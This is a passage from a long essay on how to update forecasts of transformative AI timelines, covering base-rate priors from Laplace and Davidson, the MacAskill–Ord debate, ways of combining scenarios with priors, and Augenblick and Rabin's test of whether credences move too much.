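If forecasters keep underestimating AI on benchmarks, their dates for transformative AI may be too late as well. Someone who didn't foresee how quickly models would master mathematics probably underestimated AI progress in general, and would have based a date like 2050 on the same underestimate. The link is closest for arguments in which AI takes over AI research, since that work needs a lot of mathematics and programming. If this reasoning is right, a reader who relies on expert forecasts should shift them earlier.

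It's also possible that the forecasters misjudged the tests. Many researchers in the 1950s and 1960s believed that explaining great chess playing would explain the core of human intelligence. Computers eventually became the best chess players in the world, but this didn't lead to a machine that could run a company or a laboratory. Anyone whose chess forecast was too pessimistic would have been wrong to conclude that their forecast for general intelligence was equally so. Tsvi makes the same point about fluent conversation in discussing the "missing update". An Olympiad medal may likewise have taken less general ability than people thought. Even a very able system would still need time to change hospitals, factories and building sites.

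The tournament gives this second reading a little support, because the participants whose short-run forecasts were more accurate were about as worried about catastrophe by 2100 as the others. But that result concerns risks, not dates, and only 4 of the 38 questions it was based on were about AI benchmarks or the Olympiad.

In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews recalls meeting people who were staking their careers on AI when he considered it a bad bet. Several became leading figures in the field, and he now says he was wrong, though he doesn't think his mistake was failing to adopt their exact view of AI's dangers. They were right that AI would matter enormously, which is good evidence of their judgement but doesn't show whether their dates were right. He is also writing about people who succeeded, and those who staked their careers on technologies that failed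 are harder to remember.

Neither reading is settled, so a reader can give some weight to both. Benchmark results from 2025 should already be part of the reader's 20%. The new information is that aggregate forecasts have recently predicted AI progress too late, which affects how much to trust them. Earlier, the reader gave an aggregate of 20% three times the weight of their own 44% and planned around 26%. If they now think the aggregate should have been 25%, they get about 30%. If they think errors in benchmark forecasts are irrelevant to forecasts of transformative AI, they stay at 26%.

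### What a failed warning proves

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* that people shouldn't stop listening to warnings that powerful or dangerous AI may be close just because they have heard them for years. He imagines a doctor whose patient wants to take an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg might not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and at 500 mg. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

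The doctor warned only that one of those doses might kill. The lower the probability a warning gives to a harm, the less it counts against the warning when the harm doesn't happen. Alexander's example is the fear that Russia might use a nuclear weapon if the West sent Ukraine better arms. Suppose one theory gives this a 2% chance each time the West sends a new weapon, another gives it no chance, and both theories start at 50%. After three new weapons and no nuclear attack, the first theory's weight relative to the second is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or 0.94, so its probability falls only to 48.5%. If it had given a 90% chance each time, its probability would have fallen to 0.1%.

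Small misses do add up, and after 50 of them the 2% theory would be down to 27%. Alexander also limits his argument to events that become more likely as something increases, such as the dose of a drug or the abilities of AI systems. If a pundit predicts before every election that the winner will become a dictator, the risk doesn't rise from one election to the next, so people should gradually stop believing her.

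The argument is appealing partly because it can excuse almost anybody. Someone who warned about AI for ten years without giving a probability can later claim to have meant a 2% chance, and nobody can check. The defence works only for people who gave a number at the time or were plainly describing a small risk. It doesn't cover Simon, who said what computers would do within ten years, or a forecaster who says transformative AI will probably arrive by a certain date.

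The essay that implies an 80% chance of transformative AI within five years contains a forecast of this second kind. Suppose five years pass without transformative AI. That outcome had a 20% chance if the essay was sound and an 80% chance if it wasn't, so the reader's probability that it was sound falls from 40% to about 14%. This is a large drop, though even a sound forecast of 80% would fail one time in five.

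Forecasts that something won't happen soon fail less often, but each failure loses the forecaster more credit. When an AI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad, a forecaster who had put the chance at 50% had given that outcome about 22 times the probability the superforecasters had. If no AI had managed it by then, the superforecasters would have given the outcome only about twice the probability that forecaster had. Counting how often each side has been wrong is therefore misleading, because a sceptic about transformative AI can be right every year for decades and lose most of the accumulated credit in the year it arrives.

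## Joining a scenario to a base rate

Sceptics about transformative AI can point out that researchers have been trying to build human-level AI since a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and in 70 years nobody has succeeded. That record still leaves some chance of success in the next five years. A reader needs to estimate that chance from the record alone before deciding how far a persuasive scenario should move them.

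### Seventy years without success

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked on a similar problem. He asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the chance of a sunrise is the same every day but unknown, and that before any sunrises are observed, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

For AI, let p be the chance of success in any one year. The chance of m failures in a row is then (1 − p)^m, which averages 1/(m + 1) over all values of p between 0 and 1. So 70 failures in a row had a probability of 1/71 at the start, and 75 had a probability of 1/76. Now that 70 have happened, the chance of five more is

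(1/76) / (1/71) = 71/76

That leaves 5/76, or 6.6%, for success within five years.

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, applied this rule to AGI, defined as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. Davidson found the rule far too optimistic. In 1956 it would have given researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten, although ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast. Counting in months instead of years would have raised the ten-year figure to 99%. After 70 years of failure the unit hardly matters (6.7% with months, 6.6% with years), but the high starting probability still inflates the answer.

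Davidson's main correction is to start with a lower chance of success in the first year, 1/N. In his preferred version, the chance for the next year after n years of failure is 1/(N + n). Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. Davidson's central estimate for N is 300, which gives even odds of success within the first 299 years. After 70 years of failure, the chance of success is 1/370 in the next year and 5/374, or 1.3%, in the next five.

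He chose 1/300 by considering how often serious scientific fields achieve the ambitious technologies they aim for, and how often a new technology transforms work and society. He calls all these arguments fairly weak and favours a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, which gives five-year chances between 0.5% and 2.9%. In this model, the decades of failure lower the annual chance only from 1/300 to 1/370, so they matter less than sceptics tend to suggest. Anyone who thinks AGI is much less likely than this in the next decade or so must have expected, before anybody had tried to build it, that it would take many centuries.

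Davidson also changes what counts as a trial. A calendar year is a crude measure of effort in a fast-growing field, so he tries counting each 1% increase in AI researchers' total years of work. He assumes that research fields typically grow by 4.3% a year and AI research by about 11%, so AI gets through these trials about two and a half times as fast. This raises his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%. If he instead counts increases in the computing power used to train the largest systems, the estimate rises to 15%, because computing was getting cheaper while companies were spending much more on it. His overall estimate in 2021, averaged over several versions, was 8% by 2036, and he found anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

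The table applies three of these methods to the five years from 2026. The last column gives the likelihood ratio that would take each prior to 20%.

| Method | Chance within five years | Ratio needed to reach 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 6.6% | 3.5 |
| Davidson, counting years | 1.3% | 18 |
| Davidson, counting growth in research | 2.6% | 9.5 |

A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, Epoch AI's 2022 explanation of the framework, calls the approach useless because nobody can say what a "first trial" of building AGI is. Davidson accepts that research isn't really a series of independent attempts, but replies that the framework only has to produce a reasonable spread of probability over the effort AGI might require. When he modelled AGI as a series of steps that researchers must complete in order, the annual chance was much lower at first, but after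 a few decades the two models' results were within a factor of two of each other. This supports the shape of the curve, but the 1/300 still rests on his judgement.

### What the 20% already contains

The record of failure leaves out everything else people know about AI, such as what language models can do and how quickly they have improved. A reader who started from Laplace's 6.6% and now gives transformative AI a 20% chance has already treated that knowledge as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 3.5.

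If an essay presents the same facts again and the reader multiplies their odds by another 3.5, they go from 20% to 47% without having learned anything. To avoid this, they can start from 6.6% and count all the evidence once, or start from 20% and count only the essay's new evidence.

The choice of prior also affects which evidence should still change the estimate. Someone whose prior measures effort by growth in research or computing has already counted the investment boom. If they then read an argument that AI must be close because spending is rising so fast, they should give it little or no extra weight.

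A reader who finds Davidson's 1.3% more convincing than Laplace's 6.6% can use the table to check a 20% estimate. To defend it, they have to believe that recent AI progress is 18 times as likely in a world where transformative AI arrives within five years as in one where it doesn't. If that ratio seems too high, they should lower their estimate before they open the essay. The check is rough because AGI could arrive some years before it transforms the world, in which case the prior for transformative AI should be even lower.

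### Four ways to combine them

Multiplying the odds is the standard method when the reader can estimate how probable the new evidence is under each hypothesis. It works well for the result of a planned test. People can seldom estimate those probabilities directly for a scenario, so they often use a weighted average instead.

In the 1970s Kahneman and Tversky proposed a procedure for correcting intuitive forecasts, such as an editor's guess at how many copies a book will sell. The forecaster chooses a reference class, finds its average, makes an intuitive estimate, and judges how well such estimates predict results. They then move the estimate back towards the average:

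forecast = average + predictability × (intuitive estimate − average)

The editor should forecast average sales if her intuition has no predictive value, and trust it completely if it predicts perfectly. For the reader at 20%, with a predictability of 0.4, the result is 0.2 + 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.2), or 44%. The soundness formula gives the same figure because it has the same form when the fallback equals the prior. But the 0.4 means something different in each formula. In the soundness formula it is the chance that this particular essay can be relied on, while in Kahneman and Tversky's it describes how well estimates of that kind have matched reality. Kahneman and Tversky's figure is easier to measure for books than for essays on AI.

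Karnofsky suggested a third method in 2011, when he was evaluating charities. He treated the prior and the new estimate as two uncertain measurements of one quantity and weighted each by its precision, which is one divided by its variance:

new estimate = (prior / V₁ + argument's estimate / V₂) / (1/V₁ + 1/V₂)

Here V₁ is the variance of the prior and V₂ is the variance of the argument's estimate. Suppose a reader expects to wait 20 years for transformative AI, and the estimate in an essay is five. It makes sense to measure such waits in halvings, and five years is two halvings from 20. If the essay's estimate is as uncertain as the prior, the reader should move one halving, to ten years. If its typical error is twice the prior's, its variance is four times as large, so it gets a fifth of the weight and the reader should move to about 15 years. An estimate of 15 months, with a typical error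 four times the prior's, would move the reader only to 17 years. A bolder claim can therefore justify a smaller update if it is also much less reliable.

Weighting by precision has a serious drawback for timelines, because the combined estimate is always more certain than either of the two original estimates, even if they contradict each other. When one source gives five years and another gives 50, a reader shouldn't become confident that the answer is about 16.

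The fourth method, mixing whole distributions, avoids this. The reader takes the essay's probability for each period, does the same for their old view, and averages them period by period. With a weight of 0.4 on the essay, the result might look like this:

| Transformative AI arrives | Essay | Old view | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 80% | 20% | 44% |
| In 5 to 15 years | 15% | 20% | 18% |
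| Later or never | 5% | 60% | 38% |

The first row again gives 44%, but the mixture also keeps the possibility of a long wait. Using the mixture is better than averaging the median dates. If the essay's median is three years away and the old view's is 25, the weighted average is about 16 years, but the mixture gives a more than 60% chance that transformative AI arrives within those 16 years.

Scott Alexander's forecast in *My AI Opinions* is an informal example of mixing. He gives AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, a lower threshold than transformative AI, a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and bases his early dates on the growing length of tasks that AI can complete. He reserves part of the remaining 25% for the possibility that AI develops like a normal technology, as some smart people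 expect. In the single story he finds most likely, AI that meets his threshold arrives in 2031, three years before his median, so someone who read only that story would think he expected it sooner than he does.

Readers should discount the essay only once, whichever method they use. Allowing for flaws reduced its likelihood ratio from 16 to about 3, and the example of friends who pass on convincing essays gave a ratio of 1.5, but both methods estimate the same quantity. Selection matters because it lets more unsound essays through, and the 40% chance of soundness should already reflect that. A reader who took the ratio of 3 and cut it again because a friend had recommended the essay would count the same problem twice and end at about 32% instead of 44%.

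### How low can a prior go?

Some people think even 1.3% is far too high. They argue that if AI could determine humanity's whole future, its arrival soon would make ours one of the most important times there will ever be, which is unlikely because so few times can be.

In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill (2019) calls a time influential if someone who cares about the very long-run future could achieve a lot by using extra resources then. If civilisation lasts n centuries, he gives each one a 1/n prior of being the most influential. Since civilisation might last for an enormously long time, he puts the prior for our own century at 1 in 100,000 or lower.

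Raising a prior of 1 in 100,000 to 10% takes a likelihood ratio of about 10,000. MacAskill points out that a medical trial that just meets the usual standard of significance provides a ratio of about 3, and that the arguments about AI are informal and had received little criticism from outsiders. He also argues that people at the most influential time would surely see what looked like strong evidence of it, but that early Christians, people in the Reformation and those who lived through the world wars might have thought they saw such evidence too. If this happens in even one ordinary century in 100, the ratio is at most 100, which raises the prior only to 1 in 1,000. He concludes that someone who believes they live at the most important time ever should suspect their reasoning, just as someone who deals a pack of cards in perfect order should suspect that nobody shuffled it.

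Ord replied in the comments that this argument depends almost entirely on the prior. He thinks earlier centuries should get more probability than later ones, because once humanity goes extinct or locks in its values for good, no later century can be decisive. He applies Laplace's rule to the roughly 2,000 centuries of *Homo sapiens*, which gives about a 1 in 2,000 chance of a decisive event in the next one. He then measures history in human lives instead of years. About one in 20 of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so by this measure the coming century is a much larger share of history, and the prior rises to 5%. A version of the rule that he prefers gives 2.5%. From 5%, a likelihood ratio of about 2 is enough to reach 10%.

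MacAskill answered that Ord was assigning a prior to a different claim, that a decisive event will happen this century, whereas his own claim was that we live at the most influential time. He argued that Laplace's rule gives absurd results for a claim like his. The first person ever born would have to assign a 50% chance to being the strongest person who will ever live, even if she knew that billions would follow. And if everyone knows there will be exactly three people, the rule gives them chances of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12 of being the strongest, which add up to only 3/4, even though one of the three people must be the strongest.

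Ord agreed that the rule doesn't suit superlatives of that kind when the total population is known. He uses it when one event rules out later ones. He objected that MacAskill's approach implied that extinction in the next century was almost impossible, whatever the evidence. But he conceded that his own prior, measured in centuries, gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance that the decisive event would not have happened already. Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, later criticised both of MacAskill's main arguments and found his definition of influence ambiguous.

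The two men were discussing different claims. Transformative AI could arrive in 2030 without making this the most influential time in history, just as the steam engine was transformative without being the last great invention. MacAskill's tiny prior applies to the claim that this is the most influential time, so it can't be used to dismiss a forecast of when a technology will arrive. It does apply to an essay that also says the next five years will decide everything for ever. A reader can accept much of such an essay's case for early arrival and still doubt that further claim.

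Karnofsky suggests in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) that when people call a forecast too wild to believe, they have in mind some simple way of looking at it that makes it very unlikely. For example, a founder who says her company will be the next Google may have a good argument, but there are millions of start-ups and very few become as successful as Google. Karnofsky looks for a comparable reason to doubt transformative AI this century.

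He starts by reasoning that if humanity will probably found a stable civilisation across the galaxy within 100,000 years, each century has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the crucial one. His own view requires a probability about 100 times higher, so it needs more support. But he notes that the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, which already makes this an unusual time. Steady recent growth is a better reason for doubt, and it makes him sceptical of forecasts of transformative AI by 2036 or earlier. Over thousands of years, though, growth has mostly accelerated, and in one projection of that longer trend it becomes explosive between 2043 and 2065.

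Karnofsky concludes that there is no enormous burden of proof. Comparing his forecasts with Davidson's priors gives an idea of how large it is:

| By | Davidson's prior | Karnofsky's credence | Implied likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8% | Just over 10% | 1.3 |
| 2060 | 13% | About 50% | 7 |
| 2100 | 20% | About 67% | 8 |

A ratio of 7 or 8 is far smaller than 10,000, but it is still more than most single essays justify. Karnofsky needed that ratio from all his evidence about AI combined, which is much easier to defend.

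### Choosing the past cases

Ord and MacAskill reached different priors partly because they placed our century in different reference classes. In a 2008 debate, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed in a similar way about what happens once machines can do most human work.

Hanson compared the arrival of transformative AI to the arrival of farming and industry. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years among foragers, every 900 years among farmers, and every 15 years after industry arrived. A third jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. No single group took over the world in the earlier transitions, so he expected the gains to be spread widely this time too. Yudkowsky objected that neither farms nor factories could redesign the intelligence that invented them. He thought reference classes worked well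 for similar cases, such as student projects, which nearly always finish late, but not for an event with a new kind of cause.

Hanson's reference class contains only two transitions, and Yudkowsky is right that a cause missing from both could make the third different. But anyone can claim that their case is an exception, as the founders of most failed start-ups did. The claim that this time is different has some chance of being sound, so a reader can estimate that chance and use it to weight the two forecasts. Hanson's comparison is also better evidence about the trajectory than the timeline, because it describes how fast growth would become rather than when the change would begin.

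In his 2021 essay "Taboo 'Outside View'", Kokotajlo complained that people used "outside view" for almost any respectable-sounding method. The term originally meant forecasting from the record of similar cases, but it had come to include extending trends, deferring to experts, correcting for suspected biases and distrusting anything that sounds strange. Research on forecasting supports the original method in many settings, but that doesn't show that the others work. Kokotajlo recommends dropping the term and naming the specific method instead.

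This advice is useful because the methods disagree about AI. The record of ambitious research projects gives a 1.3% chance for the next five years, and experts who have been surprised by recent progress give a much higher one. Someone who says "the outside view is against it" could mean the 1.3% figure or a feeling that the idea is weird. Once they name the method, others can ask how well it has worked before. Davidson's approach to competing reference classes is also worth copying. He takes a rough estimate from each and weights it by how relevant the class seems, without treating any one class as correct.

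### One chain of reasoning or several

Karnofsky drew a related distinction in a 2014 essay, "Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking". In sequence thinking, a person builds one chain of reasoning from all their best guesses and accepts its conclusion. In cluster thinking, they reach a conclusion from each of several perspectives and limit how much any uncertain one can affect the final answer.

Suppose a reader gives half the weight to an aggregate forecast of 20%, a quarter to Laplace's 6.6% and a quarter to the essay's 80%. The result is about 32%. The essay's weight limits how much a more extreme estimate can change the forecast. If the essay had implied 99%, the result would be about 36%, whereas a reader who relied on the essay's reasoning alone would have gone from 80% to 99%.

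Karnofsky preferred cluster thinking for decisions but valued sequence thinking for discovering ideas and clarifying disagreements. This seems right for timelines, because finding out where an unusual argument leads requires following it to the end. Cluster thinking can also make people too conservative, especially if several of their perspectives assume that the future will resemble the past. The weights in the example are guesses too, and a reader who chooses them after seeing the results can get almost any answer.

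### Broad timelines

Ord's essay *Broad Timelines*, the source of the reader's starting one-in-five chance, applies a similar idea to the experts. Ord thinks most of us should spread our probability widely over many years, rather than have either short or long timelines, the two options people usually consider.

Ord's main reason for favoring a broad timeline is that informed people disagree so much. Anyone with a narrow timeline has to think it very unlikely that an equally well-informed person who disagrees sees the matter more clearly, though among equals that should happen about half the time. The experts' own timelines are also broader than their reputations suggest. Kokotajlo is famous for expecting AI soon, and Ord describes his forecast for AI that can match or beat the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work. Kokotajlo's most likely year is 2028, but he gives only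 a 27% chance of its happening by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to after 2050. Ord suggests that mixing the forecasts Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave in 2023 would be a reasonable approach.

The argument is strong against narrow timelines, but it doesn't determine how likely transformative AI is in the next five years. Ord and Kokotajlo both have broad timelines, yet Kokotajlo gives his milestone more than a 50% chance within five years, and Ord gives transformative AI about 20%. Their milestones differ, which explains some of the gap, but two people can both have broad timelines and still assign very different probabilities to the early years. A reader who moves from 20% to 44% after an essay can keep a broad timeline, as long as a good part of the other 56% lies decades away.

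Ord bases his planning advice on the whole range of credible arrival dates. A government minister shouldn't pick whichever credible date is most convenient, just as a mayor shouldn't ignore a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year. Ord wants governments and universities to do more to prepare for early arrival.

But Ord also thinks people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting the later dates. If transformative AI comes in 2035, the leading companies, the technology and the politics could all be different, so plans that depend on today's details may be useless. Slow projects such as founding an organisation or starting a research field would have time to produce results. Ord once thought it was too late to write another book, since a book takes about five years to have much effect. But a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives before then reduces the book's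 expected value by only about 20%. He guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after they allow for AI timelines.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, agrees with much of this but thinks most people should still focus on short timelines. He gives about a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years, a milestone that could come well before transformative AI. He also thinks work aimed at early arrival achieves more, because fewer people have done it so far, it has to fit a world closer to today's, and the danger is greater if AI comes soon. He argues that such work usually remains useful if AI comes late, whereas work aimed at late arrival helps less if AI comes early. Deferring to other experts makes his timeline somewhat broader and later, but he doesn't think this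 changes the conclusion.

A simple calculation shows how much their disagreement depends on dates. Suppose one project helps only if transformative AI arrives within five years, and another helps only if it arrives later. At a 20% chance of early arrival, the first project is the better choice only if it would do more than four times as much good in the early case as the second would in the late case. At 44%, it would have to do only about 1.3 times as much. If the first project would also do half as much good as the second when AI arrives late, as Greenblatt's point about transfer suggests, the factor at 20% falls from four to two. So even a reader who stays at 20% could reasonably work on short timelines if they share Greenblatt's view of how much more that work achieves.

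One commenter doubted that such work does little harm if AI turns out to be far away. The commenter said AI companies use the same reasoning to justify pushing the technology forward, arguing that powerful AI is coming soon anyway, so it is better for careful people to be at the front.

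## How much a credence should move over time

A reader who goes from 20% to 44% after one essay will probably read another next month, and new models and benchmark results will keep appearing in between. Probability theory limits how much all these updates together should move a credence, and checking against those limits can reveal mistakes even when each update looks reasonable by itself.

### What a credence of 20% rules out

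The limits on how much a credence should move come from conservation of expected evidence, the rule that a present credence must equal the average of the credences one expects to hold later. Suppose a reader gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within five years but expects to be at 30%, on average, next month. Today they would sell a ticket that pays a dollar if it arrives in time for 25 cents. Next month they would pay 30 cents, on average, to buy the ticket back. They can expect to lose money on trades that each looked fair or better when they made them. If they trust next month's opinion, they should move to 30% now.

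The earlier example of friends who pass on convincing essays follows this rule. A reader whose credence was 20% had about a 66% chance of receiving such an essay and rising to 27%, so their credence has to fall to about 6% if no convincing essay arrives. People who raise their credence for every good essay, but never lower it when none arrives, will end up with a credence that is too high.

The rule also limits the chance of ever becoming much more confident. Let q be the chance that the reader at 20% ever reaches 80%. If their later credences are reliable, transformative AI arrives in 80% of the cases where they get there. Those cases alone contribute 0.8q to the probability of arrival, which is only 0.2 in total, so q can't be more than 0.2 / 0.8, or 25%. The same calculation gives a limit for any other credence:

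| Credence | Highest possible chance of ever reaching it from 20% |
|---|---|
| 25% | 80% |
| 40% | 50% |
| 44% | 45% |
| 60% | 33% |
| 80% | 25% |
| 95% | 21% |

In general, nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their credence will ever double, or more than 10% likely that it will ever rise tenfold. This limit is demanding for people with very low credences. Someone who gives early transformative AI a 0.1% chance, but would go to 10% if most leading researchers came to expect it, must think there is at most a 1% chance of that ever happening.

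People often break the rule when they expect progress in the abstract and are then startled to see it. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 70% chance that next year's models will complete month-long software projects without help. They imagine using such a model and realise they would then give transformative AI a 30% chance, and 10% if the models fell short. Their credence today should already be the weighted average, 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 10%, or 24%.

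Arguments are harder to plan for than new models, because readers can't list the ones they haven't heard. They can still estimate how often essays convince them and how far their credence usually moves. A new argument may also reveal that their old credence was careless. Someone with a credence of 1% should give at most a 5% chance to its later reaching 20%. If it does, either they met something surprising or the 1% was badly chosen. If it was badly chosen, they shouldn't keep the new credence low to make the old one look better.

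### Steady movement in one direction

A rational credence should equal the average of the credences you might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. It doesn't have to be as likely to rise as to fall, because a likely small rise can balance an unlikely large fall, or the reverse. So if a friend's credence goes from 20% to 24%, then 28%, then 32%, those steps alone don't show that he should work out where he is heading and go there at once.

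The passing of time produces this pattern whenever a question has a fixed deadline. Suppose a reader gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving in the next five years and thinks the chance is the same each year. If it doesn't arrive, their credence that it will come before the deadline falls to 16% after one year, then to 13%, 9%, 4% and finally zero. They can predict this decline today with 80% confidence. They would still be wrong to go straight to zero, because there is a 20% chance that their credence will jump to 100% before the deadline. Their credence that it will arrive within the *next* five years, measured from each new year, could stay at 20%, so a forecaster needs to say which of the two they are reporting.

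Evidence also tends to favour whatever is true. Suppose a test gives the correct result 70% of the time, whether or not transformative AI is near. A reader who starts with a 20% credence that it is near has a 62% chance of seeing a result that lowers their credence to about 10%, and a 38% chance of seeing one that raises it to about 37%. They will probably become more sceptical, but they have no reason to lower their credence before they see the result.

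A credence can be likely to rise even when the event is unlikely. If the reader is 90% sure that companies will complete a planned set of huge data centres, they might give early transformative AI a 22% chance if that happens and a 2% chance if it doesn't. Their current credence is then 20%, and it will probably rise to 22%.

A long drift in a credence can still come from a mistake, and moving further in the same direction may make the mistake worse. Someone who raises their credence in early arrival a little each time another acquaintance announces a shorter timeline may be counting the same source repeatedly. If so, they should lower it again. A large jump is right when a person's doubts rested on one obstacle and that obstacle has gone. If someone was at 5% only because they were sure AI could never do original mathematics, and it then does, they should raise their credence at once rather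 than by a point a month.

### The expected total

The direction of an update is therefore a poor test of whether someone is reasoning well. A better test is to compare how much a credence moves with how much its uncertainty falls, as the study of betting odds did. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the credence, and uncertainty is the credence multiplied by one minus the credence. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) proves that movement and the fall in uncertainty are equal on average for anyone who updates correctly, whatever kind of evidence comes in.

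The proof takes one line of algebra. If a credence goes from p to p′, then

movement − fall in uncertainty = (p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

By conservation of expected evidence, the average of p′ is p, so the right-hand side averages zero at each step, and so does the sum over all steps.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with someone who watches two coin tosses and wants to know if both will be heads. Her credence starts at 25%. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 50% and then goes to 100% or zero, a total movement (the sum of squared changes) of 5/16. If the first toss is tails, it drops to zero and stays there, a movement of 1/16. Each case happens half the time, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals her starting uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75.

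Once the answer is known, no uncertainty is left. A reader at 20% who will eventually find out whether transformative AI arrived in time should therefore expect a total movement of 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. This is how much of it a single step uses:

| Step | Movement | Share of the expected total |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 27% | 0.005 | 3% |
| 20% to 44% | 0.058 | 36% |
| 20% to 60% | 0.16 | 100% |
| 20% to 80% | 0.36 | 225% |

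The last row doesn't prove that a reader who jumps to 80% has made a mistake. The 0.16 is only an average, so a large step is fine as long as the reader could also have taken a different one. Suppose a reader at 20% is about to see a report that has a 25% chance of taking them to 80% and will otherwise take them to zero. Moving to 80% produces a squared movement of 0.36, with another 0.16 expected later, while moving to zero produces only 0.04. The average is still 0.25 × 0.52 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.16.

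Repeated swings are much more suspicious. Each move between 20% and 60% uses up the whole 0.16, yet a reader who keeps swinging ends up no surer. The chance of going from 20% to 60% is at most 1 in 3, and the chance of then returning to 20% is at most 1 in 2. One round trip therefore has a chance of at most 1 in 6, and two have a chance of at most 1 in 36. Demski could test his own swings this way with a record of his probabilities.

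A reader who adopts whatever credence the latest essay implies might go from 20% to 80% and then to 5%. The squares of those two changes add up to 0.92, almost six times the total of 0.16 expected for a Bayesian who starts at 20% and eventually learns the answer.

Discounting each essay helps, but perhaps not enough. Suppose a reader gives every essay a 40% chance of being sound, and the essays alternate between implying 80% and implying 5%. The reader's credence will soon swing between about 33% and 52%. Each swing adds about 0.035 of squared movement, so five essays exceed the 0.16 the reader should have expected over five years. Someone who reads this much can't use 40% as their usual estimate of an essay's soundness. If they expect to read 60 persuasive essays over the five years, and essays account for half of all their movement, a typical essay should move them by three or four points.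 They can still go to 44% for an exceptional one.

### How often to make small changes

In *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, Thomas Kwa uses similar mathematics to estimate how often people should adjust their credence that AI will destroy humanity. If a credence starts at 50% and moves up or down one percentage point at a time until it reaches zero or 100%, it takes 2,500 steps on average. If the evidence comes in evenly over ten years, that is four or five steps a week.

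A commenter named Lawrence agreed with the mathematics but thought the conclusion depended heavily on the size of the steps. With steps of ten points, the average number of steps falls from 2,500 to 25. If someone at 50% instead thinks that disaster could come without warning at any time in the next ten years, their credence would fall by about a tenth of a point each week without disaster, and they would probably make at most one large update.

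A reader who starts at 20% and moves only in one-point steps would take 1,600 of them on average, or about six a week for five years. But if they think transformative AI would arrive without warning, they should lower their credence by about a third of a point for each month it doesn't arrive, and otherwise leave it alone. The expected sum of squared changes is 0.16 in both cases. How often to update therefore depends on how much the reader can learn in advance, which can't be determined from the mathematics.

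Kwa replied that sudden jumps and quiet periods don't rule out frequent small changes. The S&P 500 often moves 1% in a week, though it moves 10% in a week only a couple of times a decade. He and Lawrence agreed that rounding superforecasters' small updates into fewer, larger ones makes their near-term forecasts worse. They also agreed that people shouldn't try to make a 1% update every week, because fixating on individual news articles is a bad way to forecast.

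Another commenter checked their own updates against this calculation. Their credence often moved by five points within one to three weeks. Starting from 50%, they should have expected about 100 such changes in ten years, or a little less than one a month, so they concluded that they were updating too much. Mood may have been part of the cause, since it affects the number a person reports but is not evidence about AI.

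### What the test found

Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to more than 3,000 forecasters who predicted nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' credences moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. People who moved unusually far on one event tended to do so on others, so excess movement seems to be a lasting habit.

Augenblick and Rabin found no such excess in two other sets of predictions. During baseball games, a program's estimates of each team's chances moved slightly too little for the uncertainty they resolved. Betting odds on sports events moved by about the right amount on average, once they removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise. But the later study of betting showed that errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

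A 20% excess is fairly small, and people who forecast AI may do worse. The tournament's forecasters regularly learned the answers to their questions, while people with long AI timelines may wait decades. AI forecasters also get a lot of weak evidence about a distant event, and people overreact most under those conditions.

The test detects credences that tend to drift back towards 50%. In the formula above, a step has excess movement if a credence above 50% falls or one below 50% rises. Overreacting to new evidence can cause this drift, and so can neglecting what one already knew. A reader who treats each essay as the first they have read makes the second mistake, moving a lot and ending up less certain than they should be. The test can't distinguish these causes or detect errors in steps that start at exactly 50%.

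The test also needs plenty of data. If someone starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin can rule out correct updating with 95% confidence once total movement exceeds 2.69, which would take about 17 swings between 30% and 70%. They suspect the true threshold is closer to 1.31, or about eight swings. A single record can't prove that someone updates too little, however little it moves, because someone who sees little evidence should hardly move. For a set of many credences, they recommend the standard statistical version of the test only when total movement is at least 3. Few people have kept a record of their AI timelines long enough for that.

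### Average and median dates

Most public forecasts of transformative AI give a date, and dates are harder to test than probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values, however erratic, could come from someone who updates correctly. Repeated jumps between 0.01 and 0.99 would be very strange if the only possible outcomes were 0 and 1, but trivial if the outcomes ranged from −1,000 to 1,000.

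To tell whether a forecaster overreacted, we need to know how uncertain she was beforehand as well as how far her expected arrival year moved. The expected squared movement equals the expected fall in the variance, which measures how spread out the possibilities are. Suppose her expected year moves from 2050 to 2040, a squared change of 100. If her standard deviation was 30 years, her initial variance was 900, and the squared change is only a ninth of it. If her standard deviation was ten years, the squared change equals her entire initial variance.

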